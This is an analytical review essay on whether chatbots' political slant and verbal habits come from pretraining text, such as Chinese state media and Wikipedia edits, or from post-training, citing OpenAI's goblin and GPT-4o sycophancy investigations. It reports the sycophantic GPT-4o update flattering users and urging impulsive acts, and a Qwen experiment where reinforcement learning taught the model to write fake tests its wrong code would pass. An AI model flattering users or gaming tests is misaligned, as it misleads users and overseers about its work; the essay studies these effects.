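Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit, then gave them a political questionnaire. The models generally moved toward the politics of the added text, though most of the shifts were small. The bias also carried over into practical tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation, as Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) note in their summary of the work in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*.

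The starting model was the same and only the extra text differed, so the text caused the shift, which shows that partisan Reddit posts can change a model's answers. But neither model was a chatbot, and a questionnaire of agree-or-disagree statements is a crude measure of what a model writes in conversation. The partisan text also came last and in concentrated form, so it had far more weight than the same posts would have if they were scattered through a web corpus. The experiment also doesn't show why a model leaned one way before the extra training.

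### Chinese state media as a test case

Waight, Yang and colleagues make the most thorough case for the influence of a particular source in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Their collection of what they call state-coordinated media had about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that appear to follow scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Their argument draws on six studies that provide different kinds of evidence.

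| Study | What the researchers did | Main result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open web corpus for state-coordinated wording | 1.64% of the Chinese documents share long passages with it | The text is available |
| 2 | Asked commercial models to finish typical state-media phrases | Models finished 3% to almost 10% of them | The models probably saw the text |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on state-scripted news | Its answers became more favorable to China's government | Causal, in one small model |
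| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | The Chinese answers were more favorable to China | Causal for the language, correlational for the source |
| 5 | Repeated study 4 with real users' questions | Same direction | As in study 4 |
| 6 | Compared 37 countries | Less press freedom went with more favorable answers in the country's own language | Correlational |

CulturaX, the corpus in study 1, contains about 189 million Chinese documents. Waight and colleagues counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Human coders who checked pairs just above the threshold thought at least 85.6% of them involved copying. The match rate was much higher for political subjects, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mention particular leaders and institutions.

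Good Authority reports that such text is 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares copied text found anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

Study 2 checked whether commercial developers had filtered the material out. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of a twenty-word phrase and counted the phrase as memorized if the model closely reproduced the other ten. Official Chinese is formulaic, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen. The researchers tested for this and found that the state-media openings had more possible continuations in ordinary web text than the comparison phrases did. The models had therefore probably seen the phrases. This doesn't show that the phrases changed the models' opinions, since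 a model can also memorize a slogan from critics who quote it.

**The training experiment.** Study 3 supplies the causal link. The team started with Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, and trained separate copies on three sets of documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
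- random Chinese web pages, with state-coordinated text removed

Every copy then received the same short instruction training, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each copy with a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction training, and judged which answered questions about China more favorably. The copy trained on just 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it and called China a democracy.

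All three sets made the model more favorable, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. The useful comparison is between scripted and unscripted news, because both are Chinese journalism under state control. The larger effect of the scripted articles therefore came from something other than their language and general subject. The topic categories were broad, though, so the two sets may still differ somewhat in what they discuss.

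The result held when the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. It weakened when they translated the instruction data into Chinese, so it may not carry over fully to commercial models, which go through far more post-training in many languages. The 64,000 examples come to at most 33 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, but they came almost last in training, and Waight and colleagues point out that recent text probably has more influence. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but not how large the shift would be in a model trained on the same articles among trillions of other words.

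Outside researchers can't retrain commercial models such as ChatGPT or Claude, so studies 4 and 5 looked for indirect evidence of training on state media. The effect in study 3 was strongest when the questions were in Chinese, so commercial models trained on the same material should also describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked each question in both languages and translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which was which. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favorable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

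With AI models as judges, the figure for China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These figures, which Fortune (2026) repeated, are the percentage of comparisons in which the Chinese answer was the more favorable of the two, not the percentage of Chinese answers that were pro-government. The difference between the two answers could have been small or large, and both could have been critical.

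The comparison varies only the language of the question, so the language certainly causes the difference, but the reason is less certain. Answers in Chinese didn't favor Britain or the United States, which rules out general politeness as the explanation. Several models' Chinese answers did favor Russia and North Korea, as one might expect if the models had learned Beijing's foreign policy along with its domestic politics. But Chinese speakers with no ties to the state may also write more warmly about China than English speakers do, and developers may train their models differently in the two languages. The studies of commercial models can't separate these causes.

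Study 6 covered languages with at least 70% of their speakers in a single country, so that one government's media would make up much of the available text. The team asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language. In countries with little press freedom, the local-language answers tended to be more favorable to those in power. In the freest countries, the answers differed little between the two languages, or the local-language answers were less favorable.

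Press freedom correlates with other things, such as wealth and the amount of text available in a language, so Waight and colleagues tested some alternative explanations. They asked the models about China and the United States in the same languages and didn't find the pattern, so the models weren't simply more flattering in certain languages. They also used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, in case English text was unusually hostile to authoritarian governments. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet when that language was Chinese. These checks make the main rival explanations less likely, but the evidence is still correlational.

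The researchers say that no one study is decisive, but argue that media control best explains the results of all six. That seems right, and the evidence is good that state control of the media affects what commercial models write in some languages. But no one knows how much of the difference between languages it accounts for, because no one has pretrained two comparable models, one with the state-coordinated text and one without.

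### The same tests on newer models

By the time the *Nature* paper appeared, the makers of the models it audited had retired most of them, so the team repeated the audits on newer models. Team member Solomon Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how much more the newer models favor its government in the local language than in English. A correlation that strong means the countries lie close to a line, but it doesn't measure how biased the answers are. *Cross-National Audit*, on the project's website, plots China as a reference point beside the original 37 countries, so the set of countries varies slightly between accounts.

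The Chinese-English difference also persisted. According to *Model Audit*, all nine newer models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The team now excludes from this comparison any question that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

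Messing also found that newer models complete far more of the state-media phrases. The increase is hard to interpret. Larger models memorize more, which could explain it, but *Memorization Evidence* notes that the newer models were also explicitly told to continue the text without comment and could write four times as much. The scoring accepts a match anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer has more chances to contain one. The comparison kept the older models' original, shorter answers.

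DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most interesting exception. Its Chinese answer was the more favorable one only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China and described the political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". The team's *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compared different models in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both Chinese and English, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. The gap between languages is thus a poor measure of a model's overall slant. The web alone also doesn't easily explain DeepSeek's answers, because its competitors learned from the English web too and answer quite differently. DeepSeek may have used a different mix of data, or the difference may come from post-training, as in Bladon's account of geopolitical bias.

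### How much state media is on the web

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, by Li and colleagues, presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, released in October 2026. The articles all come from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web text for pretraining. The paper defines state media broadly, to include both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and outlets under state editorial control such as Russia's RT.

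State media of every kind is rare in English, making up 0.36% of pages in 2013, about 0.6% at its peak in early 2017, and 0.19% in 2025. But the share of state-media pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Part of the rise came around 2016, when controlled outlets' pages more than doubled. The rest came in late 2024, when independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web pages and controlled outlets mostly didn't. Such blocking can make a web corpus more slanted even if no one writes new propaganda.

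The 93% figure is based on 2025 labels, which the researchers applied to every year. In 2025, the source of those labels reclassified the parent agency of Voice of America as controlled. With labels from 2022, the rise was from 33% to 82%.

The shares are much larger in languages with little text online. State media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. It also supplies 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but those outlets are independent. This distinction fits Waight and colleagues' study 6, where the tilt toward the government appeared in countries with little press freedom and not in the freest ones. A large state broadcaster doesn't seem to produce the tilt unless the state controls its coverage.

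For Chinese, Li and colleagues found a state-media share of 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in study 1. The two teams used different corpora and counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted state-coordinated wording wherever it appeared. Only 12% of the matches Waight and colleagues found were on known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked every official website would still collect most of the text.

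The dataset shows how much material is available for models to learn from, but not how training on it affects them. In their only experiment on model answers, Li and colleagues gave models state-media articles to consult when answering, which involves no training. A natural next step would be to test whether models are especially favorable to governments when answering in Uyghur or Belarusian, as the view predicts.

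### Edits to Wikipedia as a test of one named source

Few studies test the influence of a single, named source. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on supermarkets, restaurant chains and politicians. The paper concludes that the edits have already shaped how leading AI models handle animal welfare. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the paper discloses its authors' ties to animal-welfare research organizations.

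The researchers used two attribution methods and an ablation. With TrackStar, they ranked 72 Wikipedia sections, half of them edited by the group, by their influence on Llama 3.1 8B. For questions about animal welfare, the edited sections filled 68% of the top five places. For other questions about the same companies and people, they filled 52%, about the share expected by chance. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited sections and 118 random Wikipedia passages, and used MAGIC to calculate each one's effect. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for animal-welfare questions were edits by the group.

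The contrast with unrelated questions is a good control, since it shows that the edited sections' effect wasn't just due to their length or better writing. But in both tests, the edited sections made up half of the pool and were the only ones, or nearly the only ones, about animal welfare, so the comparison was weak. One would expect text about hen cages to help a model predict other text about hen cages more than a passage on store locations does.

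For the ablation, the team trained one model on the edits and another on the random passages, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On animal-welfare text, perplexity was 11.9 before fine-tuning, 8.4 after training on the edits, and 12.4 after training on the random passages. Perplexity can fall because a model has learned a topic's vocabulary, regardless of the opinions its output expresses. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot tells its users.

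In *Assert, don't describe*, a follow-up by the same lead author, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote 50 questions, each with two candidate answers in almost the same vocabulary. One answer favored animal welfare and the other reached a different conclusion. When they also matched the vocabulary of their training passages, differences in perplexity nearly vanished, because the models had been learning words.

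On the new questions, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B both preferred the pro-welfare answer 48 times out of 50 before any further training. Text from 125 Wikipedia edits may have contributed, but an opinion this consistent in two companies' models more likely comes from a great deal of writing by many people. The preferred answers also tended to be phrased a little more directly, which may explain part of the preference.

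Brazilek and Dunn then trained the models on short passages that differed in one feature of style. Passages that asserted a position, through words like "cruel" or firm claims, left the models more favorable to animal welfare than neutral versions did. Hedged or purely sensory descriptions had the opposite effect. Most of the passages about animals lowered Llama's preference for animal welfare below its starting level. If the pattern holds in pretraining, a neutrally written encyclopedia should pass on facts more effectively than opinions. That would make Wikipedia less likely to be a main source of political slant, though experiments with 100 short passages are weak evidence about training on trillions of words.

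The claim about leading AI models rests on an estimate that the effect shrinks only two to five times in a much larger corpus. The calculation compares 15 trillion tokens of training text with the roughly 1 trillion on which the researchers say the small model was pretrained. But the measured effect came from fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of which were the edits, not from that pretraining. The edits' share would therefore fall from half of the training set to a few pages among billions, a far larger drop than the roughly 15-fold difference used in the calculation.

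### From an effect to an explanation

Nearly all the causal evidence here comes from adding text to the training data, while popular explanations are about what would happen if the text were missing. The effects of adding and removing text can differ a great deal.

Take a topic with 1,000 documents in the corpus, of which 700 lean left, and suppose that a model's answers lean left in the same proportion. One website supplies 100 of the documents, and 90 of those lean left. Training the model further on that site alone would push it from 70% toward 90%, an impressive result. Removing the site leaves 610 left-leaning documents out of 900, or 67.8%. The drop is only 2.2 percentage points. In general, under this simple assumption,

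drop from removing a site = site's share of the text × (site's slant − slant of the rest)

A site explains much of a model's opinion only if it supplies a large part of the text on the subject and leans differently from the rest. Wikipedia makes up far less than 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Even if it supplied 1% of the text on a political question and took only one side, while the rest was evenly split, removing it would change the answers by half a percentage point. Real models don't average documents this neatly, and some corpora repeat Wikipedia several times. Still, Wikipedia's influence would have to be much larger than in this example for Sacks's complaint to explain a strong slant.

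Defenders of the web view can reply that many sources lean the same way, so removing one is not a fair test of whether it had any influence. Brazilek and colleagues make a version of this argument, noting that the facts in the edits also appear in news reports, trade publications and press releases. They take this as a reason to expect the edits' influence to survive in large models. It is a reason to expect the opinion to survive, but it also means the edits themselves matter less, because the other sources would be enough to produce the same opinion.

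The reply does support the general view, because a web that leans left as a whole could make models lean left even if no single site mattered. Ceron and colleagues did find more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in open corpora. Musk blames the internet in general, so his explanation is vaguer but easier to defend than one that singles out Wikipedia or Reddit. It still needs a test, such as pretraining one model on the usual text and another on a politically balanced selection.

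State media is the one case that involves both a named source and many websites. When thousands of sites carry the same wording because a government department wrote it, it makes sense to name the department, and removing a single site is the wrong test. The narrow claim is that the state's own articles cause the slant. But in study 3, random Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favorable to China's government, although the team had removed the state-coordinated text. Deleting the state's articles from a corpus would therefore probably leave part of the slant in place. The broad claim, that state *control* causes the slant, is consistent with this result, since censorship also shapes what ordinary people publish. Testing that claim would require a comparison with a model trained on what Chinese people would have written under a free press, and no such text exists.

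Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text online and few speakers abroad. Reddit and the English Wikipedia meet few of these conditions, because their contributors argue with one another and write in English, which has more competing text than any other language. The findings about state media therefore lend little support to the idea that either site gave chatbots their politics.

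## The view that behavior comes from post-training

According to the post-training view, a model finishes pretraining able to write in almost any voice and argue almost any side, and the developer's example conversations, raters and reward signals determine which voice the public hears. People who blame the web for a chatbot's habits tend to overlook this later training and so, on this view, blame the corpus for choices the company made. Bladon's account of geopolitical bias is one version of this view.

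The view is attractive partly because it can explain why a chatbot's manner can change within a week, faster than the web does. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and each involved new post-training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI writes that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the finished model's behavior.

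A reward signal can also pass on a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge model's preference, such as one between elephants and tigers, could reach another model through the judge's scores alone. Replacing the scores with rankings made no detectable difference, so the order of the answers was enough to carry the trait. In both setups where the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the judges differed, the transfer disappeared. That part made up just a few percent of the variation in the reward, so a developer could easily overlook it.

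Post-training explanations can be as untested as Musk's remark about the internet. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines chatbots' fondness for emphatic corrections that begin with "Not X". It attributes the habit to marketing copy on the web and to RLHF, which it calls "probably the decisive one". But it compares chat models with human writers, not with base models, and it acknowledges that its measurements can't settle the cause. The most detailed evidence about a verbal habit comes from a company's investigation of its own model.

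### OpenAI's goblin investigation

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful personality. The company could look at user traffic, reward scores and training data that outsiders never see, so its account is about as good a view of a commercial model's training as the public gets.

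The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can almost triple in frequency and still be rare, and the company wasn't alarmed.

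**Goblin mentions by personality.** The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and to undercut pretension with humor. Nerdy answers were 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

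OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread the mentions of goblins more evenly. This reasoning is sound, though limited. If the model had simply picked up the word from people writing about goblins more online, there would be no reason for two thirds of the mentions to fall in the one fortieth of answers that used the Nerdy setting. Something about that setting must have made the model use the word more often.

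But web text can't be ruled out entirely as a cause. A model could learn from fantasy forums that nerdy people joke about goblins, and then do the same whenever it is prompted to be nerdy. People who choose a Nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI accepted that the prompt explained part of the quirk, but it suspected training because the habit seemed to grow with each release.

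OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. Among the reward signals, the one designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A reward unaffected by these words would have done so in about half.

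Since the answers differed in more than one word, the comparison can't show whether the reward favored goblins themselves or the playful style that tends to come with them. Scoring the same answers again with the creatures swapped out would distinguish the two, but OpenAI's account doesn't include such a test. Either possibility would explain the habit, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that only appeared alongside what the reward favored. The difference matters more for fixing the habit, because if the reward favors playfulness in general, filtering out goblins may only lead the model to mention other creatures.

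The reward applied only when the model answered under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of its goblin mentions came in answers without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and the company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's ordinary answers.

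OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can carry the habit into the next model's training data. The reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

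### Which steps were causal tests

Most of these findings are correlations, though they fit together well. The rise after GPT-5.1 comes from comparing two models that surely differed in many ways. The search of the fine-tuning data shows that it mentioned goblins and that GPT-5.5 could have learned from them, which is the same kind of evidence as finding state-media phrases in a web corpus. The reward audit is stronger than an ordinary correlation because developers know that reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The training curves show that the timing fits, though other rewards were shaping the model at the same time.

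OpenAI intervened three times. In mid-March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This tested the setting's effect on what users saw, but it didn't change the model's weights, so it can't show how the habit got into them. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appears twice in the published prompt and also bans mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. An instruction like this suppresses a habit but doesn't show where it came from.

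The third intervention, the only one that could have confirmed the explanation, was to remove the reward from training and filter out examples with creature words. But OpenAI gives no rates from before and after, and it made both changes together, so even a sharp fall wouldn't show how much the reward and the recycled examples had each contributed. Researchers can try to trace a habit to particular preference pairs when a developer publishes them, but OpenAI released neither the reward nor the data, so outsiders can't supply the missing evidence.

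In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of whether a habit trained under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers that mention goblins, using a single system prompt in each run, and then counted goblin mentions under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under the training prompt and in an average of 50.5% under the others. For Qwen, the rates were 56.0% and 39.4%. After training under a playful-mentor prompt, however, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

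Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt. Training under a prompt that brings out something close to this persona would change the model's answers everywhere, while a more distinctive prompt would mainly change the answers given under that prompt. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Across 15 prompts and four habits, the larger this distance was, the less the habit spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

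That seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, because its Nerdy prompt also describes a playful mentor, but the two teams measured spread differently. Suppose training raises goblin mentions from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.1% of all others. Both rates have risen tenfold, which OpenAI would report as transfer. The gap between them has also grown from about 1 to about 10 percentage points, which Zhao and colleagues would report as a habit that didn't spread. OpenAI's figures don't rule out this pattern, and the 78-fold difference between Nerdy and other answers suggests something like it.

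The small-model results also make the feedback loop more plausible. If goblin answers written for Nerdy users later became training examples for the ordinary assistant, the model was learning the habit under the kind of prompt from which it spreads most. Training history can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins without any system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under other prompts. The gap between sycophancy under the training prompt and elsewhere shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, so their developers should expect habits to spread beyond the prompts they were trained under.

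Zhao and colleagues used examples to teach their model to mention goblins, whereas OpenAI's model picked up the habit through rewards. Their only reinforcement learning experiment was about cheating on coding tasks. Qwen was trained under a programmer prompt and learned to write a fake test that its own wrong solution would pass, which it did in 49.8% of answers. It did the same in 53.6% of answers under a prompt that explicitly prohibited such tricks. A rewarded habit can evidently survive a change of prompt, though a programming prompt may be closer to the default persona than a playful mentor prompt is.

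Pretraining is still relevant to the goblins. Reinforcement learning can only favor answers that the model writes, so the reward must have brought out metaphors that the model had already learned, presumably from human writing. But the reward better explains what puzzled people, which was why the goblins were becoming more common and why this was happening in OpenAI's models.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

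A year earlier, OpenAI had to explain a more serious change. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them toward impulsive acts. By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognized a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

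OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account of May 2 explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward, along with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. On this account, the model already tended to flatter users, and the update mostly weakened a restraint on that tendency.

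The behavior appeared with the update and went away when OpenAI restored the old version, which is good evidence that the update as a whole caused it but doesn't show which part was responsible. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report training a version without the thumbs-up reward. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported at the time that two commentators had pointed to a change in the system prompt as a possible cause.

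Independent research makes the reward explanation plausible. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several relevant studies. In one, Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's stated view often get higher ratings, and that training on those ratings can make answers less truthful. In another, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models agreed with false beliefs more often, and their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. Neither study examined the GPT-4o update, but the second shows directly that post-training for a pleasant manner can produce sycophancy.

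OpenAI's checks before the launch suggest why nobody stopped it. The company had no test for sycophancy, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, relying on users' approval even though it had just trained the model to win that approval.

### "Delve" and the Nigerian annotators

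The best-known story about post-training is about "delve", a word ChatGPT often uses. In early 2024 people noticed that it was appearing 10 to 100 times more often than a few years before in articles on PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Willison's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* summarizes an explanation that Alex Hern suggested in The Guardian that April. Companies such as OpenAI send annotation work to countries like Nigeria, where English is excellent and wages are low. Formal writing in Nigeria has a slightly different vocabulary, in which "delve" is an ordinary word. So the annotators may have voted for answers written in their own kind of English, and ChatGPT may have learned to write it. Willison called this "a pretty solid theory".

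The theory claims that preference training made models use "delve" more, and that it did so because the annotators came from a place where people use the word more. These claims need separate evidence, because preference training could have increased the use of "delve" wherever the annotators lived, for instance if hurried readers take such words as a sign of quality.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, first identified the words that needed explaining. They searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024, and kept 50 after dropping those whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write almost 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones and checked which of the 50 words it used more often than the human authors had. That left 21 focal words, among them "delve", "intricate"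 and "underscore".

The possible causes they considered were the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, the model's architecture, the algorithms, the request to write in a scientific style, and RLHF. They found no evidence that the training text was responsible. ChatGPT used the focal words far more often than preprint abstracts, news text or Wikipedia did. These sources are only stand-ins for OpenAI's secret corpus, but it would be strange if a web corpus used "delve" much more often than all of them.

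Juzek and Ward also looked for the focal words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples of about a million words for most varieties of the language. The words weren't especially common in any variety. This is weak evidence against the Guardian's theory, because a million words is a small sample for rare words.

#### Evidence that post-training raised such words

To see whether the cause lay in the architecture or in later training, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which share an architecture. They measured how well each version predicted human abstracts and abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The base model predicted ChatGPT's text slightly worse than the human text (1.633 against 1.616), while the chat model predicted it clearly better (0.886 against 1.051). Something in Llama's post-training had therefore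 moved it toward the way ChatGPT writes. Juzek and Ward note that the focal words might not have caused the difference, since ChatGPT's abstracts have other peculiarities.

In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and had each version complete them. The base version used "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, and the chat version used it 124.9 times. For "nuanced", the rates were 0.6 and 51.4. Of 32 words that researchers had identified as typical of AI writing, 28 were more common in the chat version.

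This is good evidence that post-training made these words more frequent, at least in Llama. It's weaker evidence that preference training was the cause, because the chat version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward set those stages aside because nobody had linked them to word overuse. That seems premature, since developers often have other chatbots write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and a model could pick up "underscore" from an older model without any rater preferring it.

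The explanation still lacked evidence that raters like such words. In their first paper, Juzek and Ward had asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without focal words, but the result was inconclusive. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants preferred the other abstract. The word was notorious by then, and they may have recognized it as a sign of AI. The design was also flawed, because making ChatGPT include a word like "surpasses" can spoil an abstract if the word doesn't fit the topic.

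The second study avoided both problems. Llama wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract on its own, and the researchers picked pairs of similar length that differed in how many chat-model words they contained. They discarded every version with "delve" or another notorious AI word. They recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, because companies often hire annotators there. The researchers excluded careless participants, and the rest chose the version with more chat-model words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

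Juzek and Ward argue that training can turn a preference this slight into heavy overuse. The mathematics of preference training supports them, up to a point. RLHF and DPO usually assume that the log-odds of preferring one answer equal the difference between the two answers' rewards, which here is ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. In theory, a fully trained model then follows the rule

new odds of writing A rather than B = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

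where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the word-heavy version becomes 2.6 times as likely relative to the plainer one. With β at 0.02, it becomes about 120 times as likely. Whether the raters' small preference can explain a large effect thus depends on how far the developer lets the model drift.

It can't explain "nuanced", however, the word whose use rose most. Participants chose the word-heavy version in only 46.6% of the pairs where it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% of the others. A reward learned from these choices would, if anything, have made "nuanced" rarer. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had become wary of this word too. If they are right, it's getting harder to recreate the judgments of the original annotators, who had never heard that such words were a sign of AI.

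#### Evidence that Nigerian usage raised them

The African raters' slight preference for AI words is weak evidence for the Guardian's theory because Juzek and Ward had no comparison group. Raters in Chicago or Leeds might have made the same choices. The paper leaves several explanations open, including dialect, the annotators' youth and the nature of the task. Almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so young annotators might have adopted them earlier than other people. The researchers had also removed "delve", the word that started the argument, from the test, so the result doesn't show whether raters prefer it.

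Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, compares Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. In March 2024 Scale AI, which supplies annotation to AI developers, cut off access to its Remotasks platform in Nigeria. Meta had released Llama 2 eight months before and released Llama 3.1 four months after. If Nigerian annotators worked on Llama 2 and not on Llama 3.1, only Llama 2 should have moved toward Nigerian English during post-training. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, in which it later bought a 49% stake, but this is an inference, because no one outside the companies knows who rated either model's answers.

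Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models answer the same questions, counted every pair of neighboring words in the answers, and compared the counts with those from samples of Nigerian and American writing. Chooi measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | How much closer to Nigerian English |
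|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The analysis uses difference-in-differences. It takes the change during Llama 2's post-training (0.0182 − 0.0149 = 0.0033) and subtracts the change during Llama 3.1's (0.0133 − 0.0149 = −0.0016), which leaves 0.0049. The subtraction is meant to cancel out the effects post-training would have on any model's style. Chooi describes the result as Llama 2 moving toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moving away from it.

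The table supports a weaker description. Both chat models are farther from Nigerian and American English than their base models are. Llama 2 moved farther from American English than from Nigerian English. The two base models were already closer to the Nigerian sample than to the American one, by three times the net effect Chooi found, although they had learned mostly from a web dominated by American English. That suggests the measure reflects differences in genre between the two samples, a problem Chooi acknowledges. If so, a model that starts to write more formally could seem to move toward Nigerian English.

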